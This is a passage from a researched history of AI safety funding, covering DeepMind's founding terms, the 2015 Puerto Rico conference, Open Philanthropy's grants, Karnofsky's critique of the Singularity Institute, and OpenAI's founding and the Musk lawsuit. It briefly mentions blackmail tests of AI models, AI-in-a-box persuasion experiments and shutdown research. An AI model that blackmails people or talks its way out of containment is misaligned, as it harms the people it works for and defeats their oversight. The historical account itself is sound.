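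Besides money, the founders asked for an outside board to oversee the ethics and safety of what they built, and a ban on military uses of their technology. According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman was the most eager of them to press Google about the board. Hassabis also hoped the world's best researchers would gather in one careful team, something like a Manhattan Project for AI, so that nobody would have to race.

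The oversight board met at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among its guests. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, a new rival, and Hassabis felt that they had used what they had heard against him. millicosm calls the plan a complete failure. No such board exists today, and Google has fully absorbed DeepMind and sells military technology to the American government. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

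"Complete failure" is a fair description of the written terms. The founders gave up their majority on the company's board the day they sold. After that, their main way to enforce a promise from Google was to threaten to resign, and that threat weakened once Google could find talent elsewhere. Protecting a safety agreement through a sale would require someone outside the buyer with the power to enforce it.

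The people stayed involved after the terms had stopped applying. DeepMind built a technical safety team, which was still tiny in 2016. Its researchers produced some of the work described earlier, including the 2016 paper with FHI on interrupting an AI safely and the repeat of the shutdown test. In 2017, Legg and other researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI showed that people could train an AI by judging which of two clips of its behaviour they preferred.

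Even this protection depends on who is in charge. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models.

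### If Thiel had said no

In 2010 AI could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat, and most investors turned DeepMind down. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis as recalling that "finding initial funding for this was very hard." The blog's author, an angel investor, admits that he would have refused too, because DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no plan for getting either.

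David Gammon, an eccentric British financier, was the nearest thing to another backer. He saw a religious side to AGI and told Mallaby that it meant "finding God's algorithm", but nobody knows whether he would have invested $2 million. Founders Fund was also unusually suited to the bet, because Thiel didn't let his partners vote on investments. He thought voting led a firm to choose companies nobody objected to, so he let one partner with enough conviction push a deal through. At an ordinary firm, Nosek's colleagues would have outvoted him.

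Tallinn is a more plausible substitute for Thiel than any ordinary firm. He was rich, he was already giving to the Singularity Institute, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. Thiel was therefore easier to replace, but only with another donor from the same small circle. In 2010, an investor who took AGI seriously had very probably got the idea, directly or indirectly, from the people around the Summit.

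This scarcity did not last long. In the autumn of 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet, and large companies began competing for anyone who could build such systems. If Thiel found AI too fashionable by the end of that year, Hassabis could surely have raised money elsewhere by then, two years after the Summit. He would also have kept trying. As Mallaby told Ferriss, Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university if that had been possible, and the company was only a means to this. A refusal in 2010 would therefore have delayed DeepMind by somewhere between a few months and two years. A delay of only a few months is quite possible, since investors put in £15 million about a year after the first round, although by then DeepMind had staff and Thiel's name to show them.

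Founding DeepMind later might have mattered more than the length of the delay suggests. DeepMind hired many of its best people before competition for AI researchers grew, when they were cheap to hire and had few other options. By 2015 its payroll and related costs came to £44.3 million a year, more than it had raised in total as an independent company. If DeepMind had been founded in 2012, it would have had to outbid Google and Facebook for the same researchers. Hassabis and Legg might have taken jobs at one of them instead, with no company to sell and so no chance to set conditions on a sale.

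Google would have had a strong AI group even without DeepMind. It started its own deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011 and bought Hinton's small company in 2013. Its researchers outside DeepMind later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the company developed its own AI chips. millicosm makes much the same point in a review of Mallaby's history, which the reviewer thinks gives Google too little credit. Google Brain and DeepMind merged only in 2023, after ChatGPT caught Google unprepared.

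Google Brain would have been a poorer substitute in some respects. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It used this to master Atari games in 2013 and to beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Its later work on predicting the shapes of proteins won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other laboratories were working on proteins, but few could have spent so much on a problem with no obvious profit. If the Summit brought that result forward by even a year, biologists gained a good deal from it.

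The safety work is harder to credit to DeepMind alone. Some of the best-known early research on practical safety problems came from Google Brain in 2016, so Google would have had people working on the subject anyway, although several of them had ties to the early field. But Google would probably have lacked an AI chief who had thought since before 2010 that the technology could end badly. Hassabis's influence was real but limited, as the fate of the oversight board shows.

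Mallaby leans towards thinking a race to build AGI was inevitable. If so, it was worth having at least one early competitor whose founders took the danger seriously, and the introduction to Thiel did some good at almost no cost. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and points out that hostile governments have agreed on limits for nuclear weapons. If the companies could have avoided a race, the institute may have added to the danger it warned about by helping to finance one of the first entrants.

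The Summit's donors could not have planned any of this. In 2010, they were paying for talks about the future. Even if the conference brought DeepMind forward by a year, DeepMind still needed Nosek's persistence, £40 million from later investors and nearly $10 billion of research funding from Google over the following decade before it made much difference to the world. The Summit deserves some of the credit or blame for the timing, but much less for what DeepMind became.

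## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the arrival of large donors

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old and run entirely by volunteers, hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that brought AI safety its first large donors. DeepMind's three founders helped to organise it. The institute invited leading AI researchers to spend three days with people who had worried about AI for much longer. By the summer, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had committed more than $11 million to AI safety, over six times what the field had spent in 2014.

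### Three days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the organisers, programme and guests. Besides Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, the scientific committee included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Stuart Russell, who had written the standard AI textbook with him. It also included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the mostly sceptical Asilomar study of 2009. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. This probably helped, because many AI researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious.

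Much of the programme dealt with nearer-term problems, such as jobs, autonomous weapons and liability for deaths caused by self-driving cars. One three-hour session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered the early field's main worry. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Selman gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Legg and Vernor Vinge. So Vinge had some contact with the people who took up the problem, although Wei Dai had not known of any.

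About 80 people attended, according to the Future of Life Institute's review of the year (Conn 2015). Roughly a quarter of those in the group photograph belonged to MIRI, FHI or the institute. The others included Tomaso Poggio, who had recently thought that machines able to describe pictures were twenty years away, and Ilya Sutskever, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others later that year.

In its account of the meeting, the institute lists Tallinn, itself and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge as supporters, but gives no cost. If travel, rooms and meals cost $3,000 per person, which is only a guess, the total was about $240,000.

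By the end of the conference, almost all the attendees had signed an open letter. It called for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and endorsed a longer document setting out research priorities. According to Conn, thousands of people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The letter was so broad that a researcher who cared only about the reliability of self-driving cars could sign it. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and sent representatives to the meeting, did not take the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that researchers had begun to fear superintelligence, though they are better evidence that well-known scientists no longer minded being associated with the subject.

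### Musk's gift and the 37 projects

When the conference ended, Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants and received nearly 300 applications. On 1 July 2015 it named 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million.

The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $1,186,000, its first grant for AI safety. It did so partly because Musk had given his $6 million on the condition that the institute spend $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use none of the money for the second and third years, so the institute could hardly spend the full amount if it chose any short projects. Open Philanthropy helped some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and its own money let the institute fund others.

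The winners included three projects on how an AI could learn what people want by watching what they do. MIRI received a grant for work on aligning superintelligent systems. Other teams studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, how to keep weapons under human control, and how AI would affect the economy. Oxford and Cambridge got a joint centre for AI policy.

The grants were small, averaging about $194,000 per project, and many had to last three years. The organisers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected the tight budgets were one reason the winning projects included so little work on deep learning. This was a serious gap, since deep learning became the basis of nearly all the systems that safety researchers now study.

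Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results after a year and a half. The teams had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked worth funding and would probably not have happened otherwise. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen any of the six policy projects itself. These judgements were quick and made with little confidence, but they suggest that about a third of the projects were clearly good uses of the money.

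The review also provides rare evidence of what additional funding achieved. Without Open Philanthropy's contribution, about eight of the 37 projects, which cost roughly $150,000 each, would not have been funded. Six of them had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, so these marginal projects were not obviously worse than the rest. However, the institute might have been able to fund some of them anyway by trimming other grants.

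Open Philanthropy also became more worried that academics would relabel the work they already planned to do as AI safety. But the publicity may have attracted government money. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for similar wording in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

### Karnofsky's objections

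Open Philanthropy could have started funding AI safety much earlier. Karnofsky first heard the Singularity Institute's case from Michael Vassar and others in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and he accepted much of it. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a good place to give money. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit, where Hassabis and Legg met Thiel.

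In 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the institute in an exchange that GiveWell published. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. He admitted it was hard to estimate their value so long before anyone needed them. Karnofsky said this was exactly his concern, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

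In May 2012, Karnofsky set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that the system's goals were good, and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail the first time and this one allowed no trial run. He also thought the programmers could choose the wrong values, express the right ones badly, or give the machine a faulty picture of the world.

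Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer option, which he called a tool. A tool works out which action would score highest on some measure and reports it, along with the likely results and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, compares many routes, scores them and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Since programmers could apparently separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky saw no reason to build the more dangerous kind. He also thought a very intelligent tool could help work out how to make a safe agent, so research done without one might be wasted.

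Karnofsky also doubted that the future would resemble the institute's scenario. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. Programmers might also find that making an AI intelligent and making it helpful were much the same job. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant. Combined with his first estimate, this implied a chance of less than about 1% that the institute's theory would both matter and work.

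Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of saving the world would make the institute the best charity. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected this argument. Yudkowsky had coined the name "Pascal's Mugging" for cases where a tiny chance of a vast reward overrides everything else.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Its staff believed they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw few achievements to support this. Its best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on AI. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for that cause and wait for a better organisation. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

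### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. He had no management experience when he took over in 2011, and had found that he could solve most problems by reading expert advice and following it. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. By 2012 several people were checking the bank accounts regularly, and the institute had published a strategic plan and monthly reports. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

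Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thanked Karnofsky for a rare and helpful criticism and answered the point about tools. In a comment below Karnofsky's critique, he had already argued that calling a program a tool does not make it much easier to design safely. If a program searches for the plan that scores highest on a badly chosen measure, the plan will be bad whoever carries it out. Other readers pointed out that a tool would be most useful for plans too complicated for its users to understand, which they would have to follow on trust.

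One reader, a systems administrator, thought people would turn tools into agents to save themselves trouble. In his own work, he wrote programs that answered a question, and once a program did so reliably, he let it act without asking him. This was a good forecast. Companies now sell AI agents that operate computers and write software, because customers want the work done more than they want advice on how to do it.

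Karnofsky's other doubts, about the usefulness of the institute's theory and the distinction between intelligence and helpfulness, have held up better. Developers make language models useful partly by training them on people's judgements of their answers, so helpfulness and ability are more closely connected than the institute expected. But the blackmail tests showed that the connection is far from complete.

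### What he thought he had got wrong

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the danger from AI seriously. He explained why in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

Until about 2012, he had assumed that every important question had experts. Since no obvious experts supported the institute, he concluded that the experts knew of strong counterarguments they had not bothered to explain. He guessed that one of these was the difference between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the dangers of AI, or embarrassed by them, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them.

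Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Some did, but Russell agreed with its central point. Karnofsky found none of the criticisms he read convincing, and no AI researcher he came across used his own argument about tools. He heard from friends that many of the ideas were new to their colleagues, so the experts' silence may not have been evidence against the argument.

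Reports from Puerto Rico confirmed this for him. He concluded that no academic field specialised in the question, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Technical developments also weakened his case for tools. In reinforcement learning, a good agent seemed easier to build than a good tool, and researchers could not easily see how deep learning systems reached their answers.

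Karnofsky did not think he had been unreasonable. He said he had understood the arguments, discussed them at length with their supporters, and changed his mind because of new observations. This is plausible, but he could have made some of these observations earlier. Anyone in 2008 could have asked twenty AI researchers whether they had a good answer to Yudkowsky. It would have taken a few days, and MIRI's supporters could have done it too.

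The harm from the delay is also easy to exaggerate. GiveWell began to consider speculative causes only in 2011, so Karnofsky could not have given the institute a large sum in 2007 even if convinced. The relevant delay was three or four years. MIRI was still saving much of its income in 2013, so it could not have quickly spent several million dollars more. His scepticism may even have helped the institute, which fixed some of the faults he had listed.

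By early 2015 Karnofsky had the opposite worry, that whatever had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, in which case the field no longer needed his money. He spent that year finding out whether it did, and also came to expect powerful AI sooner than before. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called the subject an outstanding opportunity and announced that Open Philanthropy would make it a major priority.

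### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The main early grants were these:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for the research competition | $1.19m |
| 2016 | MIRI, for one year | $0.5m |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | about $5.6m |
| 2017 | OpenAI, over three years | $30m |
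| 2017 | MIRI, over three years | $3.75m |

On the day Karnofsky published his change of mind, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest it had ever received. MIRI said the grant would help double its research team and that there was a strong chance of more funding the next year. Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records its advisers' view that MIRI's research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave the money partly because MIRI had been among the first to explain the problem and might improve.

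Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to make AI systems act on human values, received eleven times as much. Its other funders included the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Ngo's charge

In his 2026 defense of agent foundations, Richard Ngo argued that Open Philanthropy changed what people meant by alignment by giving its money to prestigious institutions. According to Ngo, Karnofsky ignored a correct argument for eight years because the people making it lacked prestige, and when he finally accepted it, he gave most of the money to others. Ngo thought MIRI had been so far ahead of everyone else that a donor willing to take risks should have given it more money than it could use.

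Ngo notes that MIRI received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2017. Dewey's explanation was that few AI researchers had taken to MIRI's approach. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take AGI seriously, so Open Philanthropy was relying on the judgment of people who had missed the problem. As the rest of the field grew, MIRI became a small part of it, and work on existing machine learning systems became the normal way to study alignment.

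Open Philanthropy's own records provide some support for this. Karnofsky described the lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about MIRI in his early thinking. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that in 2016 the funder feared a larger grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. Concern for appearances therefore affected how much money MIRI received.

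But Open Philanthropy also had reasons unrelated to prestige. It had paid for a long review of MIRI's papers and was not impressed by them. Its advisers thought MIRI's theory would not help with deep learning, and so far they seem to have been right. Russell was prestigious, but in 1995, before the Singularity Institute existed, he had also raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, so a donor who cared only about substance could well have chosen him too.

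Seeing a problem early also doesn't mean being able to solve it. Wei Dai replied to Ngo that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. More money in 2016, Dai said, might have paid for an attempt. Ngo answered that the plan would have failed safely, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Dai doubted that solving agent foundations would have made the later steps safe.

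MIRI's savings were also growing, so it probably did not badly need more money. A larger grant might still have supported similar work elsewhere, but few other groups were doing such research in 2016, and a donor would probably have had to wait years for new ones to form. Yudkowsky later called it a "huge, huge mistake" not to spend more on alignment while the field was small and unproven, although it is unclear whom he was blaming.

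### Thirty million dollars for a seat at OpenAI

Ngo's criticism is more serious where it concerns OpenAI, which was building advanced AI as well as studying its safety. OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger, unrestricted grant of $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership. Karnofsky would help oversee safety and governance, visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment. If powerful AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy thought it was better to be close to such a company than to bet on one line of research, since nobody could predict what would be useful ten years later. Doing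 safety research inside a leading laboratory could also make it more respectable and offer researchers better careers.

The page also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder for anyone involved to judge the decision impartially, though they don't prove it was wrong.

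Donors had pledged $1 billion when OpenAI began, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant looked like about 3% of its funding. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share because OpenAI had other large sources of money. Ngo cites a later report that donors had actually given only $133 million, and says the grant was more than 20% of all the donations OpenAI ever received. It was 23% if the $133 million includes the grant and 18% if it doesn't. Ngo gives this as an example of people who think they are making a marginal contribution to something inevitable and end up making a large one.

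Hoffman (2017) made a different criticism in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI cared little about the money and mainly wanted approval from a donor known for its concern about AI risk. If Ngo's figure is right, Hoffman underestimated how much the money mattered, though he may still have been right about the approval. Ngo agrees that OpenAI's reputation in alignment depended on the people who chose to associate with it.

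Someone close to the grant, who later reviewed it with Karnofsky, thought it very unlikely that OpenAI would have failed to get started without Open Philanthropy. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019, or that other donors would have given more. Critics replied that AI research is unpredictable, and that extra money lets a laboratory try more experiments before it has to impress investors.

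The effects of the board seat are even harder to judge. Defenders say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance. According to a second-hand report, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff thought the seat had led to real improvements but could not describe them because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore know how much Open Philanthropy paid but cannot see most of the results.

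### Whether the conference caused the growth

Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, a wiki chronology, reports that Nate Soares later called the conference a turning point. But Conn was writing for the institute that organised it, and Soares ran an organisation that benefited from it.

Karnofsky's account is a better test because he recorded his views as they changed. Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk in January 2014. That June, before Bostrom's book came out and seven months before the conference, Karnofsky wrote that the lack of activity was probably unjustified and that he hoped to make the subject a priority. He called the book's reception the most dramatic influence on his thinking and said the conference made him more confident. The conference probably brought his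 first grant forward by months and gave him something to fund besides MIRI and FHI.

Musk also needed little persuading, since he had publicly warned about AI the previous August. Without the conference, he might have given the $10 million to something else, perhaps OpenAI, and the 37 teams would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

By 2015, researchers were more willing to listen too. The 2009 Asilomar study, which Horvitz and Selman also led, produced neither a mass letter nor a grant programme. A meeting like Puerto Rico, however well run, would probably have achieved little then, before deep learning had begun to work.

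Before the conference, researchers who were privately willing to discuss the danger could not easily tell how many others felt the same way. They found out at the conference, and the letter then made it public. Another meeting would probably have had the same effect within a year or two, since newspapers were already covering the subject. If the conference cost about $240,000 and was responsible for even a tenth of the $11 million that followed, it still raised more than four dollars for every dollar spent.

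## The founding of OpenAI

In January 2015, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. By December he was co-chair of OpenAI, a new laboratory that intended to build AGI. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made public many of the emails the founders exchanged between January and December.

Sam Altman began the correspondence on the evening of 25 May. He told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, but the staff would be paid like start-up employees if the project worked. Musk replied two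 hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

### The plan and the launch

A month later Altman emailed Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reprints from the court file. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Besides himself and Musk, Altman suggested Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune would soon fund Open Philanthropy's work on AI.

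Altman also proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was running, then releasing it with a message that starting the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

In November Altman planned to write a safety clause into the bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' contracts would mention the rule. Musk's reply, which OpenAI (2024) published, was about the laboratory's structure instead. He wanted it to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better.

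OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December, during the year's main machine-learning conference. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google and had attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe. Yoshua Bengio was an adviser.

The launch statement promised to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", as quoted the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). In the copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), the phrase ends at "as possible". The word "safely" seems to have been added late and soon removed. Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman had traded drafts of the opening, neither of which mentioned safety. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people.

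Fan (2015) interviewed one of those people, Andrej Karpathy, that month for *Inside OpenAI*. He said that the group was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that much of its planned research looked conventional. He thought OpenAI's general vision most resembled DeepMind's. OpenAI later hired safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, but it did not begin with a safety programme.

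### A billion dollars announced, $135 million given

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them in November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. In its launch statement, OpenAI gave that figure and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

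In a March post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, about $135 million, was less than a seventh of the announced sum but more than Altman and Brockman had originally wanted to raise. Most reports from the trial put Musk's share at $38 million, while his side had earlier claimed $44 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 was therefore at least two-thirds as large as Musk's total donations.

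Even so, the announcement probably did what Musk wanted, because a laboratory with a billion dollars behind it could more plausibly ask people to refuse large offers from rivals than one with $100 million. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore rival bids. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year.

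Companies could also help OpenAI more cheaply than donors could. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. The $50 million discount was larger than Musk's total donations to OpenAI.

The $135 million was about forty times what the AI safety field spent in 2015. Some of it paid for safety research, but most of OpenAI's early work was on making AI more capable. Musk gave OpenAI roughly four times as much as he had promised the Future of Life Institute.

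### Musk and Altman in court

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported testimony from Musk's first day as a witness. Musk said he had argued about AI with Larry Page of Google in 2015. By his account, Page predicted utopia, Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the jury that this was the reason OpenAI existed.

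The dates are a problem for this story. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson put the quarrel in 2013, two years before anyone proposed OpenAI. Others have placed it at a birthday party for Musk. His birthday is 28 June, so if the party was in 2015, he had probably already agreed to Altman's plan. Musk may well have had several such arguments with Page, a close friend, and remembered the most insulting one. Those arguments would explain why he was receptive in May 2015, but the proposal came from Altman.

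Altman testified on 12 May that the founders believed no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He said that Musk wanted such control over OpenAI and, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, wanted it to pass to his children when he died. Altman defended the later for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes", since he now owned a competitor, xAI.

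On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. It did not rule on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict settled none of these questions. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk called the result a matter of timing and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

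Both men testified under oath, but they were describing events eleven years old with up to $150 billion at stake. The 2015 emails are better evidence because nobody wrote them with a lawsuit in mind. Even so, Altman had an incentive to sound worried in them, because he was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and had publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons.

### Safety, Google and ambition

Altman sounded worried about AI before he had a project to pitch to Musk. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He explained that a machine could be dangerous without being evil, just as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without malice. He also gave a version of Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals and recommended *Superintelligence*.

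The second post shows more signs of the early field's influence. Altman suggested that, past a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from any network, and that a person should approve each step of a program's self-improvement. He doubted this would stop anything but accidents, because people would be the weak link, and referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box" experiments. Yudkowsky had devised these experiments, in which he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade another person, using only typed conversation, to let him out.

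At the end Altman thanked the people who had read his drafts. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints both posts and these thanks. Altman names Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, the field's oldest organisation; Holden Karnofsky, who would become the field's main funder; and "especially" Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. So Altman was taking advice on this subject from Muehlhauser and Karnofsky three months before he wrote to Musk.

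Some of his thinking came from elsewhere. An undergraduate adviser at Stanford had convinced him that all intelligence might come from a single algorithm, and he took one of his proposed rules from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

Musk had read *Superintelligence* by August 2014. He met Bostrom at least twice in 2015, since both spoke in Puerto Rico in January and sat on a panel at an effective altruism conference later in the year. According to one person who followed these events, Altman also met Bostrom at least once that year.

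The founders' fear of Google is just as well documented. Altman expressed it in his first email, and Musk was even more emphatic in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be terrible because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk had owned shares in DeepMind before Google bought it, so he was better informed than most of its critics, but also more personally involved.

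Both fears assume that AI could become powerful enough to decide who rules, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been arguing. But the fears call for different responses. Someone who fears that AI will escape everyone's control has a reason to want all developers to slow down, including Google, while someone who fears that Google will control it has a reason to build it faster than Google. In his second post, Altman had hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", but the laboratory he proposed in May could do only the second of these.

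The best evidence of ambition comes from 2017, when the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company but fought over who would run it. In a message that OpenAI released in December 2024, Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, wrote that Musk sounded firm about owning 50 to 60% of the company. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that since he was afraid of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to choose a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They were uneasy about Altman too, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

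OpenAI chose what to release, and it had a reason to make Musk look greedy, although the email from Sutskever and Brockman was already public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. People also become more ambitious as a project begins to succeed. But Altman's plan of June 2015 already gave him and Musk two of the five votes on how to use the most powerful technology in history, and Musk agreed to it. Ambition is compatible with sincere fear here, because anyone who believes that the first AGI will shape the future, and trusts himself more than he trusts Larry Page, will conclude that he ought to build it.

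### Should AI be open?

Many people in the early AI safety field were dismayed by the conclusions Musk and Altman drew from its arguments. In an interview at the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether giving their work away would empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't. He argued that many AIs in many hands would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

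Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had long written for LessWrong, replied on his own blog. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he argued that the founders were worried about the wrong doctor. If Dr. Evil could really use a superintelligence as he wished, somebody would have solved the hardest part of the problem, which is getting such a machine to do what anyone wants. Alexander proposed a race between two other people:

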